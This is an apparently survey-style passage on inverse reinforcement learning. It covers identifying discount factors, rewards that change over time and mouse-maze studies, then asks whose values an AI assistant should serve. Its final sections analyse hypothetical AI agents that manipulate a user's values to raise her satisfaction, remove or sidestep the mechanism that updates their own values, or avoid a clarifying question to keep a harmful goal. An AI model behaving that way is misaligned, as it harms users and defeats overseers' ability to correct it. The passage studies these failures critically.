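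For example, a café gives a voucher for the tenth stamp on a card. The voucher is valid only tomorrow, when the scheme ends. A customer has either eight or nine stamps, and the observer assumes that today's coffee is worth the same to her in both cases and that not buying has a reward of 0. Tomorrow, she buys a coffee 90% of the time if she has a voucher and 50% of the time if she doesn't. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, tomorrow is worth −log 0.1 = 2.30 to her with a voucher and −log 0.5 = 0.69 without one, a difference of 1.61. Today, she buys 50% of the time with eight stamps and 81% of the time with nine, so her log-odds of buying rise from 0 to 1.45. Only the voucher can explain the rise, so 1.45 = γ × 1.61 and γ = 0.90.

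The general equation has the same form. Let c be a reference action with a reward of 0 in every state, and let a be an action with the same reward in states s₁ and s₂. Then

log [P(a|s₁)/P(c|s₁)] − log [P(a|s₂)/P(c|s₂)] = γ [D(s₁) − D(s₂)]

where D(s) is the expected value of the next state after action a minus its expected value after action c. The unknown reward of a appears in both states and cancels. The values come from the equation for a known anchor action, which contains only γ and observed probabilities. The discount factor is therefore the only unknown.

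### Why there may be several solutions

In the café example, γ appears once because the problem ends tomorrow. In a problem without an end, the future values also depend on γ, so the right-hand side contains γ, γ², γ³ and so on. As γ rises, the person cares more about the future, but the difference in future value between the two states may shrink. The same behaviour can then fit more than one discount factor.

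Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions in which discount factors of γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both solve the equation. The difference in log-odds is 0.04, which fits either a person who cares little about a difference in future value of about 0.12 (γ = 0.34) or one who cares a lot about a difference of about 0.04 (γ = 0.95). The implied reward for the action is 0.08 higher than for the reference action if γ = 0.34, and 0.28 higher if γ = 0.95.

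The number of solutions is finite if the observer excludes values of γ very close to 1. The right-hand side is a convergent power series in γ, so unless it is constant, it cannot take the same value at infinitely many points in an interval that stops short of 1. It is not constant if behaviour differs between the two states.

The equation has a single solution when the higher powers cancel. In Rust's bus problem, a new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the value of replacing an engine does not depend on the old engine's mileage. The right-hand side is then γ times a known number. However, the restriction requires two mileages with the same running costs, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable for Zurcher's buses. More generally, if the effect of today's choice disappears after the person has taken the reference action ρ times, the equation has at most ρ solutions. An observer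 with several exclusion restrictions can also keep only the discount factors that solve all the equations.

The data can sometimes refute a restriction. If the café's customer bought 95% of the time with nine stamps, the equation would give γ = 1.83, so the observer would have to reject some part of the model. The customer might, for instance, enjoy completing the card. A milder enjoyment would go undetected and make her look more patient than she is.

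Recovering the discount also depends on assuming that the observer knows the reward of the reference action up to a constant and that choices follow the softmax rule. Abbring and Daljord cite Andriy Norets and Xun Tang's finding that if the observer assumes almost nothing about how the hidden influences on choice are distributed, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits, even when utility follows a known formula. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that studies using exclusion restrictions have usually assumed a formula for utility as well, so it is unclear how much the restriction contributes to their estimates.

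### Changes in the available options

Schneider (2020), in *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, obtains a single value from the risk of losing an option. His method compares two states and two actions under three conditions:

1. Each action has the same reward in both states.
2. Each action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities.
3. For at least one action, the risk that some options will be unavailable at the next step differs between the two states.

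Suppose Ben or Cara sometimes asks to borrow a woman's bicycle for the day. Ben always returns it on time, but there is a 50% chance that Cara will keep it for another day. The owner is equally happy to help either of them. When the bicycle is at home, she rides it on 40% of days, so under the softmax rule a day without that option costs her −log 0.6 = 0.51. If she lends the bicycle to Ben 70% of the time and to Cara 65% of the time, the log-odds differ by 0.228, and

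γ = 0.228/(0.5 × 0.51) = 0.89

Because each next state has the same probability in both cases, their unknown values cancel and no higher powers of γ remain. Schneider also does not need to fix the reward of a reference action. He suggests that the method could apply to Zurcher if a strike sometimes prevented the delivery of a new engine, or to unemployed people who can work only if they receive a job offer.

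Even when there is only one solution, the estimate may be imprecise. If the owner lent the bicycle to Cara 66% of the time instead of 65%, the estimate would fall from 0.89 to 0.72. The method also assumes that people know the risk of losing an option. An owner who didn't know that Cara was unreliable would treat both requests alike, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the owner cared nothing about tomorrow. Schneider's results are theoretical, so they do not show how often real data meet the three conditions.

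### Separating present bias from patience

The quasi-hyperbolic function d(t) = bδ^t has two unknowns, the present-bias factor b and the ordinary discount factor δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated people who discount this way. Without restrictions on rewards, every pair of b and δ fits the data. Two exclusion restrictions give two polynomial equations, which usually leave a finite number of pairs. The maximum number of pairs grows with the number of periods. In a ten-period problem where both restrictions apply to the first period, up to 81 pairs could fit.

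Estimating b and δ separately is difficult even when only one pair fits. Suppose one person has b = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 and another has b = 0.9 and δ = 0.7. Both weight tomorrow's rewards by 0.63, so choices between today and tomorrow cannot distinguish them. For a reward two days away, their weights are 0.567 and 0.441. If that reward is worth 1 and the alternative is nothing, the softmax rule with β = 1 predicts that the first person chooses the reward 64% of the time and the second 61%. Abbring and colleagues find that data can give a precise estimate of the product bδ while leaving both factors uncertain.

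They recommend looking for preference reversals, the distinctive feature of present bias, and suggest that a person's willingness to restrict her own future options may be more informative. In the gym example, the sophisticated person never buys a membership because she knows she would not exercise. A contract that forced her to exercise would raise the value of buying from −1 to 1, so she would pay up to 1 for it. An exponential discounter would not pay for it, since she would expect to carry out her plan anyway.

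Abbring and colleagues' argument relies on sophistication and does not easily extend to people who misjudge their future behaviour. Fang and Wang (2015) claimed a general result for partly naïve people, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof was incorrect. Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues did show that a single solution exists for partly naïve people in a three-period model with particular exclusion restrictions.

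### Several people with different horizons

An observer can also watch several people who want the same things but differ in patience, instead of following one person in different situations. If the observer knows two people's discount factors, they can identify the shared reward up to a constant from those people's behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the case where the discount factors are unknown too. They mention intensive care doctors, who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator.

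Two existing IRL methods fail when they are extended to estimate the discount factors along with the reward. In one test with three simulated experts, Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule gave discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. The last two experts behaved differently, but with the same reward and discount factor they could do so only if their actions were equally good. The maximum-likelihood method fails because, in the version that Yao and colleagues examine, the discount factors also weight the terms of the likelihood, so the factors that maximise it may not reproduce the experts' behaviour.

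Yao and colleagues also work out what happens if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors. They assume the reward depends only on the state and experts follow the softmax rule. As in Rolland and colleagues' analysis, each expert's action probabilities give a set of linear equations. With n states and k actions, each additional expert adds nk equations but only n unknowns, the values of the states to that expert. If the equations are inconsistent, no reward fits the assumed discount factors, so the observer can reject those factors. If the equations are consistent and of high enough rank, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant, but it may be the wrong one.

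Yao and colleagues tested how often the equations rule out wrong discount factors by trying values at intervals of 0.01 in three small simulated tasks. With three experts, a reward fitted only when all three discount factors were correct. With two experts in the simplest task, every pair of different discount factors they tried had a reward that fitted. Rawat and Rust summarise the paper as showing that both rewards and discount factors can be identified from experts with different horizons. The evidence for this is the grid search, since Yao and colleagues prove no general theorem about how many experts are enough.

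Their first algorithm assumes that the experts never make mistakes. For each set of discount factors, it finds the states in which some reward could make one expert's action strictly better than another's, then picks the reward that maximises the smallest of these advantages. This prevents it from treating different experts as identical. The second algorithm assumes softmax behaviour and looks for discount factors under which a single reward reproduces every expert's discounted feature totals. Both use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new set of discount factors based on the results so far. In the simplest task, they needed at most 100 trials, compared with a million for the full grid.

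Both algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience in all three tasks, but the estimated discount factors were often far from the true ones:

| Task (second algorithm) | True discount factors | Estimated discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between a quick reward and riskier routes with more rewards | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Reaching a reward near a cliff | 0, 0.20, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

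In the grid search, only the true values had fitted exactly in these tasks. But the algorithm accepts an approximate match, and an expert with a discount factor of 0.82 can behave almost like one with 0.5 if the reward changes too. The estimated rewards were still useful for planning in 100 randomly altered versions of each task. Using them lost at most 4% of the achievable value on average, except in the simplest task, where the second algorithm lost 21%.

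All the experts were simulated and shared the same reward. If two real doctors differ because one cares more about avoiding complications, these methods would have to attribute the difference to how patient each doctor is.

### When discounting is not exponential

Suppose the observer does know the person's discount function, but it is not exponential. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour then leaves the same kind of ambiguity as under exponential discounting. Two rewards differ by *naïve potential shaping* if the naïve Q-function for one equals the naïve Q-function for the other minus some function of the state:

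Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − h(s)

*Sophisticated potential shaping* is the same relation between sophisticated Q-functions. If a person follows the softmax naïve model, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by naïve potential shaping. The same is true of the softmax sophisticated model and sophisticated potential shaping. For any reward and any h, a shaped reward exists, and the observer can compute it by working backwards from the last step. Ordinary potential shaping has a simple formula because the Q-function depends only on the present reward and the value of the next state. The naïve and sophisticated versions have no such formula because the person will weigh her later rewards differently when she reaches the next state.

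This ambiguity matters if an assistant plans with a different discount function. Suppose a person can stop for a reward of 2 or continue and collect another reward one step later. Her discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so she gives the later reward a weight of 1/2. The assistant plans with γ = 0.9.

| | Reward for continuing | Later reward | Value of continuing to her | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
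| True reward | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Under both rewards she stops 62% of the time at β = 1, so the observer cannot tell from her behaviour which is right. But the assistant would continue under the true reward and stop under the shaped one. The observer can lower the later reward by any amount h and add h/2 to the reward for continuing without changing her predicted behaviour. At γ = 0.9, this changes the value of continuing by 0.5h − 0.9h = −0.4h, so a suitable h, positive or negative, can give continuing any value.

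Skalse and Abate show that this problem is nearly universal. It arises whenever the two discount functions have different first ratios d(1)/d(0) (here 1/2 and 0.9) and the person's action affects the chance of reaching at least one later state. In those cases, for every true reward, another reward explains her behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under the assistant's discounting.

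The ambiguity can still matter when the first ratios are equal. At γ = 0.5, the assistant would discount the next step as she does but give a reward two steps away a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/3. Lowering that reward by 3 and raising the immediate one by 1 would leave her behaviour unchanged but add 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 to the plan's value for the assistant. Skalse and Abate prove that unless the two discount functions agree at every delay that could matter, the ambiguity leads to different policies in some environment.

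They conclude that IRL alone may not be enough to characterise the preferences of people who discount hyperbolically. The theorems support this, but the difficulty comes from changing the discount function rather than from hyperbolic discounting itself. In the two-room example, the person discounted exponentially at 0.9, and an assistant that planned at 0.5 could still go wrong. If the assistant in the table kept her discount function, it would give the same advice under both rewards. The theorems also establish only that a misleading reward exists, not that a particular IRL method would choose it.

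The observer in these theorems sees one environment and has no other information about the reward. In the table, knowing that continuing has a reward of 0 would be enough to recover the later reward of 3. A second environment in which the later reward took two steps to arrive, with nothing happening in between, could also help. Continuing would then be worth 3/3 = 1 to her under the true reward and 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 under the shaped one, so she would continue less often under the true reward.

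The theorems assume that the observer knows the person's exact action probabilities, her discount function, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naïve or sophisticated. A real observer would know less and so face more ambiguity. The theorems also require every course of events to end within a fixed number of steps, partly because hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum. Skalse and Abate have no exact description of the ambiguity for the resolute model, because a resolute person's choices may depend on how much time has passed. Their results about changing the discount function still apply to that model.

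### How far a wrong discount distorts the reward

The error in an inferred reward grows with the delay. If the person's true discount factor is γ and the observer assumes g, a reward that arrives t steps later appears to be (γ/g)^t times its true size. With γ = 0.95 and g = 0.9, the observer overestimates a reward ten steps away by 72% and one fifty steps away by a factor of 15.

Assuming the wrong form of discounting can cause even larger errors. Take a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day. An exponential model with γ = 0.833 perfectly fits her choices between today and tomorrow. Now suppose she is indifferent between $14.30 today and $100 in 30 days. An observer who used the exponential model and didn't know the later amount would infer that it was about $3,400. Skalse and Abate leave the general effects of assuming the wrong discount function to future work.

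In their simplest task, Yao and colleagues planned in new environments and at new discount factors, using the reward corresponding to each pair of discount factors that fitted the two experts. About 40% of these rewards led to plans that lost more than half of the achievable value on average. All the rewards had reproduced the original behaviour exactly, so testing them on more of the same behaviour would not have shown which ones to avoid.

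A wrong discount does no harm while the delays stay the same and the assistant keeps using that discount. An assistant that infers a reward of 15 at γ = 0.6 will correctly value it at 9 after a one-step delay, even if the truth is a reward of 10 at γ = 0.9. But if the assistant can change the delay, it would give up as much as 6 units of value to deliver the reward immediately, although the faster delivery is worth only 1 to the person.

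## Recovering a utility function that changes over time

The methods described so far use one reward function for a person over the whole period of observation. People's values may change during that time, as when Ana comes to care more about sleep. The observer can allow for this by letting the reward depend on time, so that r_t(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s at step t. Without further restrictions, however, a time-dependent reward can explain any behaviour.

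### Rewards with a date

Suppose a person follows the softmax rule with β = 1 until a known last step T, and π_t(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s at step t. Cao and colleagues show that their formula for the rewards that fit her behaviour still holds when every term has a date:

r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

Only the first term comes from her choices. The second removes the part of an action's appeal that comes from the state it leads to, and the third is the same for every action in a state. As before, any value function ν fits her choices, except that ν must now be zero at step T because nothing follows.

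If the observer sets ν to zero everywhere, the reward is simply log π_t(a|s), and every change in behaviour becomes a change in reward on the same date. Ana could pick new odds for her bedtime every evening, and the formula would still fit perfectly. It would also give no clue about what she will do next. (As the previous section showed, a dated reward can even imitate a different discount function.)

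If the reward can change with the date, the action probabilities do not fully determine it. On a grid with 25 squares, five actions and 50 steps, there are 25 × 5 × 50 = 6,250 unknown rewards. The action probabilities give 25 × 4 × 50 = 5,000 independent equations, which leaves 1,250 unknowns, one value of ν for each square and date. If the reward is fixed, there are still 5,000 equations but only 125 unknown rewards.

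### What a fixed reward makes possible

Suppose Ana's working week ends on Friday and she can sleep in on Saturday, so a late night on Friday has no downside for her. With her usual rewards, she goes to bed early on 65% of evenings up to Thursday but only 5% of Fridays. An observer who assumes that her rewards are fixed can infer from Friday's choices that a film is worth 3 to her, and then from Thursday's choices that 0.9w − 3 = 0.6, so a rested day is worth w = 4. If the observer instead allows dated rewards and sets ν to zero, Ana appears to dislike late nights slightly until Thursday and to love them on Friday.

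We can test the assumption against the earlier evenings. Her choices on Thursday and Friday already determine her rewards, and with those rewards the model predicts that she will go to bed early on 65% of Mondays as well. If she did so on 80% of Mondays, no fixed reward in this model would fit her choices.

Behaviour before a deadline can identify a fixed reward only if the person's actions allow enough different routes through the states. Cao and colleagues turn this requirement into two conditions. *Full access* means that the person could be in any state when she makes her last decision. Each sequence of actions also gives a list of the discounted time she can expect to spend in each state, and *full action-rank* requires n of these lists to be independent, where n is the number of states. If full access holds but full action-rank fails, many rewards still fit the behaviour.

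For example, suppose a person starts in A, from which she can go to B or C. From B she must return to A, and from C she must go to B. Over seven steps, one route puts her in A, B and C for 3, 2 and 2 steps, another for 3, 3 and 1, and another for 4, 3 and 0. Without discounting, these three lists are independent, so seven steps are enough. If every action has a predictable result and she can stay where she starts, the observer needs only one more step than it takes to reach the farthest state, which for Ana means two evenings.

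### Few changes or few goals

Assuming that a person's reward changes only rarely is weaker than assuming it stays fixed for many years. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that finds the smallest number of reward changes that could explain a person's behaviour. Working backward from the last step, it finds the longest interval that one constant reward can explain, then starts a new interval, and continues until it reaches the first step. The algorithm is fast because each check involves only a set of linear equations.

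Settling the last interval first does no harm, although it determines how valuable each state is when the previous interval ends. If a constant reward fits an interval with one set of final values, a shaped version of it fits with any other set. (The printed proof adjusts only the last reward in the interval, which would stop it being constant. Applying the same potential shaping at every step repairs the proof.)

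Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 25 squares with 50 steps and five changes of reward at random times. They scored how well the inferred intervals matched the true ones on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give. These are averages over ten sets of rewards:

| Recorded trajectories | Match with true intervals | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
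| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

With too little data, the algorithm misses real changes in the reward rather than detecting false ones, because it accepts any constant reward within the margin of error. But it needs millions of trajectories that all follow the same schedule of changes, and a real person can provide only one because they live through each date once.

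A second option is to assume that a few goals stay the same while their importance varies. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward as

r_t(s) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + α₂(t) u₂(s) + …

Each *goal map* u gives a fixed reward for every state, and each weight α drifts slowly over time. With 127 states, 20 steps and two maps, this reduces the number of unknowns from 2,540 to 294.

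Shehab and colleagues don't require the rewards to change slowly. They make each date's rewards one column of a matrix, and the matrix's rank is the number of goals needed to describe them. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

They learned rewards on an open grid and used them to predict behaviour on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that are hard to leave. The predictions had log-likelihoods of −1.252 and −1.244, close to the −1.250 and −1.222 for predictions from the true rewards. Ashwood and colleagues' method scored −1.355 and −1.278. A fixed reward scored −1.324 and −1.328, worse than assuming that the old behaviour would continue unchanged (−1.285 and −1.302).

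This comparison may favour the newer method, because the two methods make different assumptions about foresight. Shehab and colleagues' simulated person knows how her rewards will change and plans for it. Ashwood and colleagues assume that an animal plans as though its present goals will last. Suppose the value Ana places on a rested day will rise from 2 to 4 tomorrow. The probability that she goes to bed early tonight is 65% if she foresees this and 23% if she doesn't. An observer who makes the wrong assumption about her foresight would therefore get the time of the change wrong.

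### Changing goals in mice and machines

Several groups have tested such methods on recordings by Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) of mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten thirsty mice could get water at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others had not been deprived of water and had no water port in their maze.

Ashwood and colleagues used 200 short trips by the thirsty mice to recover two goal maps, one that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the entrance, or "home". Water had the larger weight at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map. It predicted held-out trips much better than methods with a fixed reward. However, it doesn't measure noise separately, so if a mouse became more careless, the weights on all its goals would appear to fall.

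Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that a mouse has one goal at a time and switches abruptly between goals. Their method alternates between estimating which goal was active at each step and fitting a reward to each goal. For the thirsty mice, two goals gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, and they called these "thirsty" and "tired". The method predicted behaviour better than Ashwood and colleagues' did, and they concluded that goals change in steps.

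The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues' method already performed better when both methods had only one goal, so some of its advantage comes from how it fits rewards. Ashwood and colleagues also use the same weights for every trip. If some mice turned for home after four seconds and others after eight, the shared weights would change gradually even though every mouse switched abruptly.

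In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of switching goals depend on the mouse's location, and the reward depend on its current and previous locations. From 238 trajectories of 500 steps, they found three goals: water, home and exploration. When the mouse was exploring, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving the water port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere. This fits the 90-second rule, since a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by waiting at the port.

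In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) replace the previous location with a neural network that summarises everything the mouse has done so far. They first simulated an agent that becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier, and the network's estimates followed this hidden "frustration". On the maze data, their method had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, against −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' method, which corresponds to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the mouse's actual choice. But the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so the score may overstate how well the method predicts.

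Sheng and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of people operating a robot arm. With four goals, the method separated approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling.

An artificial agent can also adjust its own goals. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use the last few states, including their energy and the time left, to infer how much weight to give each of several objectives. The agent samples several possible weightings and acts on the one with the highest predicted total. In a simulated food queue, where it had to balance hunger against fairness, it succeeded in 40% of episodes, compared with 25% for the best of five simpler methods. In a maze with sudden deadlines and hazards, it succeeded in 59% of episodes, while none of the simpler methods exceeded about 1%.

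These results show that changing the weights helps an agent complete a task, which is a different problem from inferring what someone else wants. The training also discourages the agent from putting weight on objectives that are currently out of reach. An observer who applied the same rule to a person would infer that she stops wanting whatever she cannot have.

### What else could have changed

A change in behaviour does not have to come from a change in values. Suppose Ana used to go to bed early on 65% of evenings and now does so on 92%. Each of these explanations fits both figures:

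| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New values | A rested day is worth 4 | A rested day is worth 6 |
| New beliefs | A rested day is worth 6, but she thinks an early night raises her chance of one by only 67 percentage points | She thinks an early night makes the whole difference |
| Habit | She decides afresh every evening | She goes to bed early out of routine on 77% of evenings and decides as before on the rest |
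| Missing state | Her job starts at ten, and on such days being rested is worth 4 | Her job starts at seven, and on such days being rested is worth 6 |

Changed circumstances might help the observer choose between the explanations, but more evenings of the same kind would not. If Ana could sleep in, she would go to bed early on 5% of evenings under every explanation except habit, under which she would do so on 78%. A week of late starts would bring her back to 65% if the cause is her job. Convincing evidence that late nights do less harm than she now thinks would also bring her back to 65% if the cause is her beliefs.

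How an assistant should respond depends on why Ana changed. If she has formed a false belief, the assistant should correct it. If her job has changed, the assistant should expect her to change back when the job does. The assistant has to decide whether to serve her old values or her new ones only if her values have changed.

A further experiment in Zhu and colleagues' paper shows how easily a model can represent a change in belief as a change in goal. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed once a mouse had learned which one it was. The method divided their behaviour into three "intentions", called exploitation, disengagement and exploration, in which the mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time. Exploration mostly occurred just after the correct spout had changed. Presumably the mice wanted water throughout and changed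 their belief about where to find it. The model's state recorded only the last three choices and their results, so a change in belief based on a longer history could appear as a change in goal.

### Adding the missing state

If a reward depends on the date only through some variable x, such as thirst, the observer can add x to the state:

r_t(s,a) = R(s, x_t, a)

In the maze, the water port seems to lose its value whenever a mouse drinks and to regain it 90 seconds later. If the state includes a timer, the port has the same reward whenever water is available, so the function R no longer changes. A timer with 90 settings would turn the maze's 127 states into 11,430, so researchers often use a shorter summary of the past, such as the mouse's previous location, which Ke and colleagues use. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024)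 infer a *reward machine* from behaviour. A reward machine is a small set of stages that records which relevant events have already happened.

This change of description can affect the predictions. A mouse that knows how its thirst grows will return to the port before it is thirsty, whereas a mouse that plans as if its goals won't change will wait until it is thirsty. Thirst also differs from the date in that the mouse can change it by drinking.

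Adding a state is legitimate when something other than the behaviour it explains constrains its values. The observer might measure the state directly, as with the time since the last drink, or change it by experiment. When experimenters withheld water from one group of mice, only that group's behaviour revealed a water goal. The added state should also improve predictions of new data, but it doesn't always. When Ke and colleagues studied mice in an empty arena, making the reward depend on the previous behaviour as well as the present one lowered the model's score on held-out data. They took this as evidence that the longer history didn't matter there, though they also suspected that their way of condensing the recordings had obscured its effect.

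The theory becomes unfalsifiable when the observer infers the state only from the behaviour and lets it change freely. For example, the observer could assign Ana a "sleepy mood" on exactly the evenings when she goes to bed early. A fixed utility function would then fit her behaviour perfectly, but nobody could predict her mood tomorrow. Using the date as x is equally uninformative, because it turns every dated reward into a fixed function of x.

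Adding more hidden goals carries a milder form of this risk. In Sheng and colleagues' robot data, the held-out log-likelihood rose from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six, with no sign of levelling off. With five or more goals, the segments became too brief to interpret, and the new goals captured small movements of the gripper. Sheng and colleagues therefore reported four goals, relying on their own judgement of what counts as a goal as well as on the fit.

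Brain measurements can partly check the inferred rewards against evidence other than behaviour. For the mice in the empty arena, Ke and colleagues compared the rewards inferred for five hidden goals with the animals' dopamine levels and found correlations between 0.04 and 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 on the same recordings. A correlation of 0.3 leaves about 91% of the variation unexplained, so the dopamine data support the inferred rewards only weakly.

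Even with a well-chosen state, a person's behaviour may not reveal everything an assistant needs to know about her utility function. Suppose a meal gives her 10 units of utility when she is hungry and 2 when she is not, and she has no control over when she gets hungry. As with sunshine in Rolland and colleagues' result, an observer cannot infer from her choices how unpleasant hunger is in itself. If the observer sets that unknown disutility to zero, an assistant that controls her mealtimes would gain 8 units of inferred utility per meal by making her wait until she is hungry.

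## Deciding which moment's values the agent should serve

Suppose Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses this example to show that an assistant may have to choose between a person's earlier and later values. The assistant can also influence her later values. If its designers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would be truly satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified. Even an assistant that knew her utility function at every moment would still have to choose which moment's function to serve.

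### Letting present people judge a later world

In 2001 Hibbard suggested that an AI could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later pointed out that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness. His two-argument utility function doesn't prevent this if the people in each possible future judge that future, because the agent can alter those people.

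His solution is a three-argument utility function, u(m, x, h′). The agent learns its model of the world from the history m, and people as they are at the end of the history x judge the future h′. The agent sets x to the present, so turning everyone into a contented addict would score badly, because people who are not addicts would judge the result.

The agent calculates the score in simulation:

1. It runs its model forward to the later world h′.
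2. It runs a second copy of the model at time x, which contains a simulated version of each person as she is then.
3. It connects the two copies, so that the simulated person can explore a short stretch of the later world by sight and sound.
4. It asks her to rate that world from 0 to 1, and averages her possible answers by their probability.
5. It averages the results over everyone.

Hibbard prefers this to asking people to write down their values, partly because people explain their own preferences badly. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women and researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many explained why they had chosen it. Real people also couldn't rate the enormous number of futures the agent has to compare.

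Further rules remove other ways to raise the score. The average includes only people who are alive now, so the agent gains nothing by creating people who are easily pleased. If the judging moment is in the future and the model predicts that someone will be dead by then, that person's score is 0, because leaving the dead out of the average would reward the agent for letting dissatisfied people die.

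The method assumes that the agent can predict what someone would say about a world she has never seen, and that her answer expresses what she values. The second assumption is normative, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Hibbard concedes that people judge a future less accurately by looking at it than by living in it, but expects most people to recognise a catastrophe when they see one.

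How the agent describes the later world may also matter. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. A designer would therefore have to prevent the agent from choosing a flattering description of each future.

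### Three plans and two sets of values

An agent can help people get what they already want, manipulate them into wanting what is easy to provide, or educate them in a way that changes some of their values.

| Plan | Score by present values | Score by the values people would hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Manipulate | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Educate | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The agent chooses to help if it uses only present values and to manipulate if it uses only later ones. If it gives both equal weight, helping and educating tie at 0.7 and manipulation gets 0.55. Education scores highest only when later values get between 50% and 80% of the weight, and above 80% manipulation does. These thresholds depend on the invented scores, so a designer who didn't know the scores in advance could not choose a safe weight.

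Using present values prevents the manipulation but also forgoes an education that people would later have rated at 0.9. It could even lead the agent to obstruct people who try to educate themselves. If the future in which they succeed also scores 0.5 by present values, distracting them and helping them with their existing aims would score higher, at 0.7. The conflict disappears if people already value learning enough to give the education a higher score, but they may not foresee what they would gain.

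Hibbard proposes regularly updating the moment whose values the agent serves, perhaps at every step. He asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and considers outdated values a bigger risk than letting the utility function change.

However, an agent whose utility function is regularly updated evaluates every plan by its current values, while it can foresee that its later decisions will serve different ones. It may therefore calculate that the best plan is to remove the update from its own program. Hibbard makes the update part of the agent's definition instead of an action the agent chooses, but this alone doesn't stop the agent from taking other actions to prevent it.

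### Agents that steer their own learning

An agent that is still learning its values can have a similar motive to interfere. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this *motivated value selection*. In the paper's example, an agent assigns a 50% probability to each of two possibilities, that it should bake cakes or that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which is right.

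Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 50% and causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore avoids the question and kills three people. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

The agent goes wrong because it knows what it would learn but doesn't update until someone tells it. Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. No action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give any utility function later. If it is certain that it would hear "cake", it must already believe that cakes are right.

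The rule has to hold given any fact, not just overall. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It plans to make three of whichever turns out to be easier, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asked a question whose answer would be that the harder one is right, it would make one of the harder thing and score 1, so it avoids asking. Asking leaves the average probability of each utility function at 50%, because either thing might be the harder one. But once the agent knows that cakes are easier, for example, the answer would be that cakes are wrong. Armstrong's stronger condition requires the agent to take this into account whether or not it asks.

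Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition in general. He offers a simpler design that compensates the agent whenever its utility function changes. If u is the old function and v the new one, the agent's score after the change is

v − (expected value of v after the change) + (expected value of u without the change)

Suppose the agent expects 5 units if it keeps u and 8 if it switches to v. After the switch its score is v − 8 + 5, so it expects 5 either way and has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But it also doesn't care how well it will be able to pursue v, so it would sacrifice any amount of what it will value tomorrow for a tiny gain in what it values today. Armstrong also mentions that it might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values, or might build other agents without one.

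### Learning that the agent cannot rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two exact conditions for a safe learning process. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change. The agent's history h then only provides evidence about which environment μ it is in:

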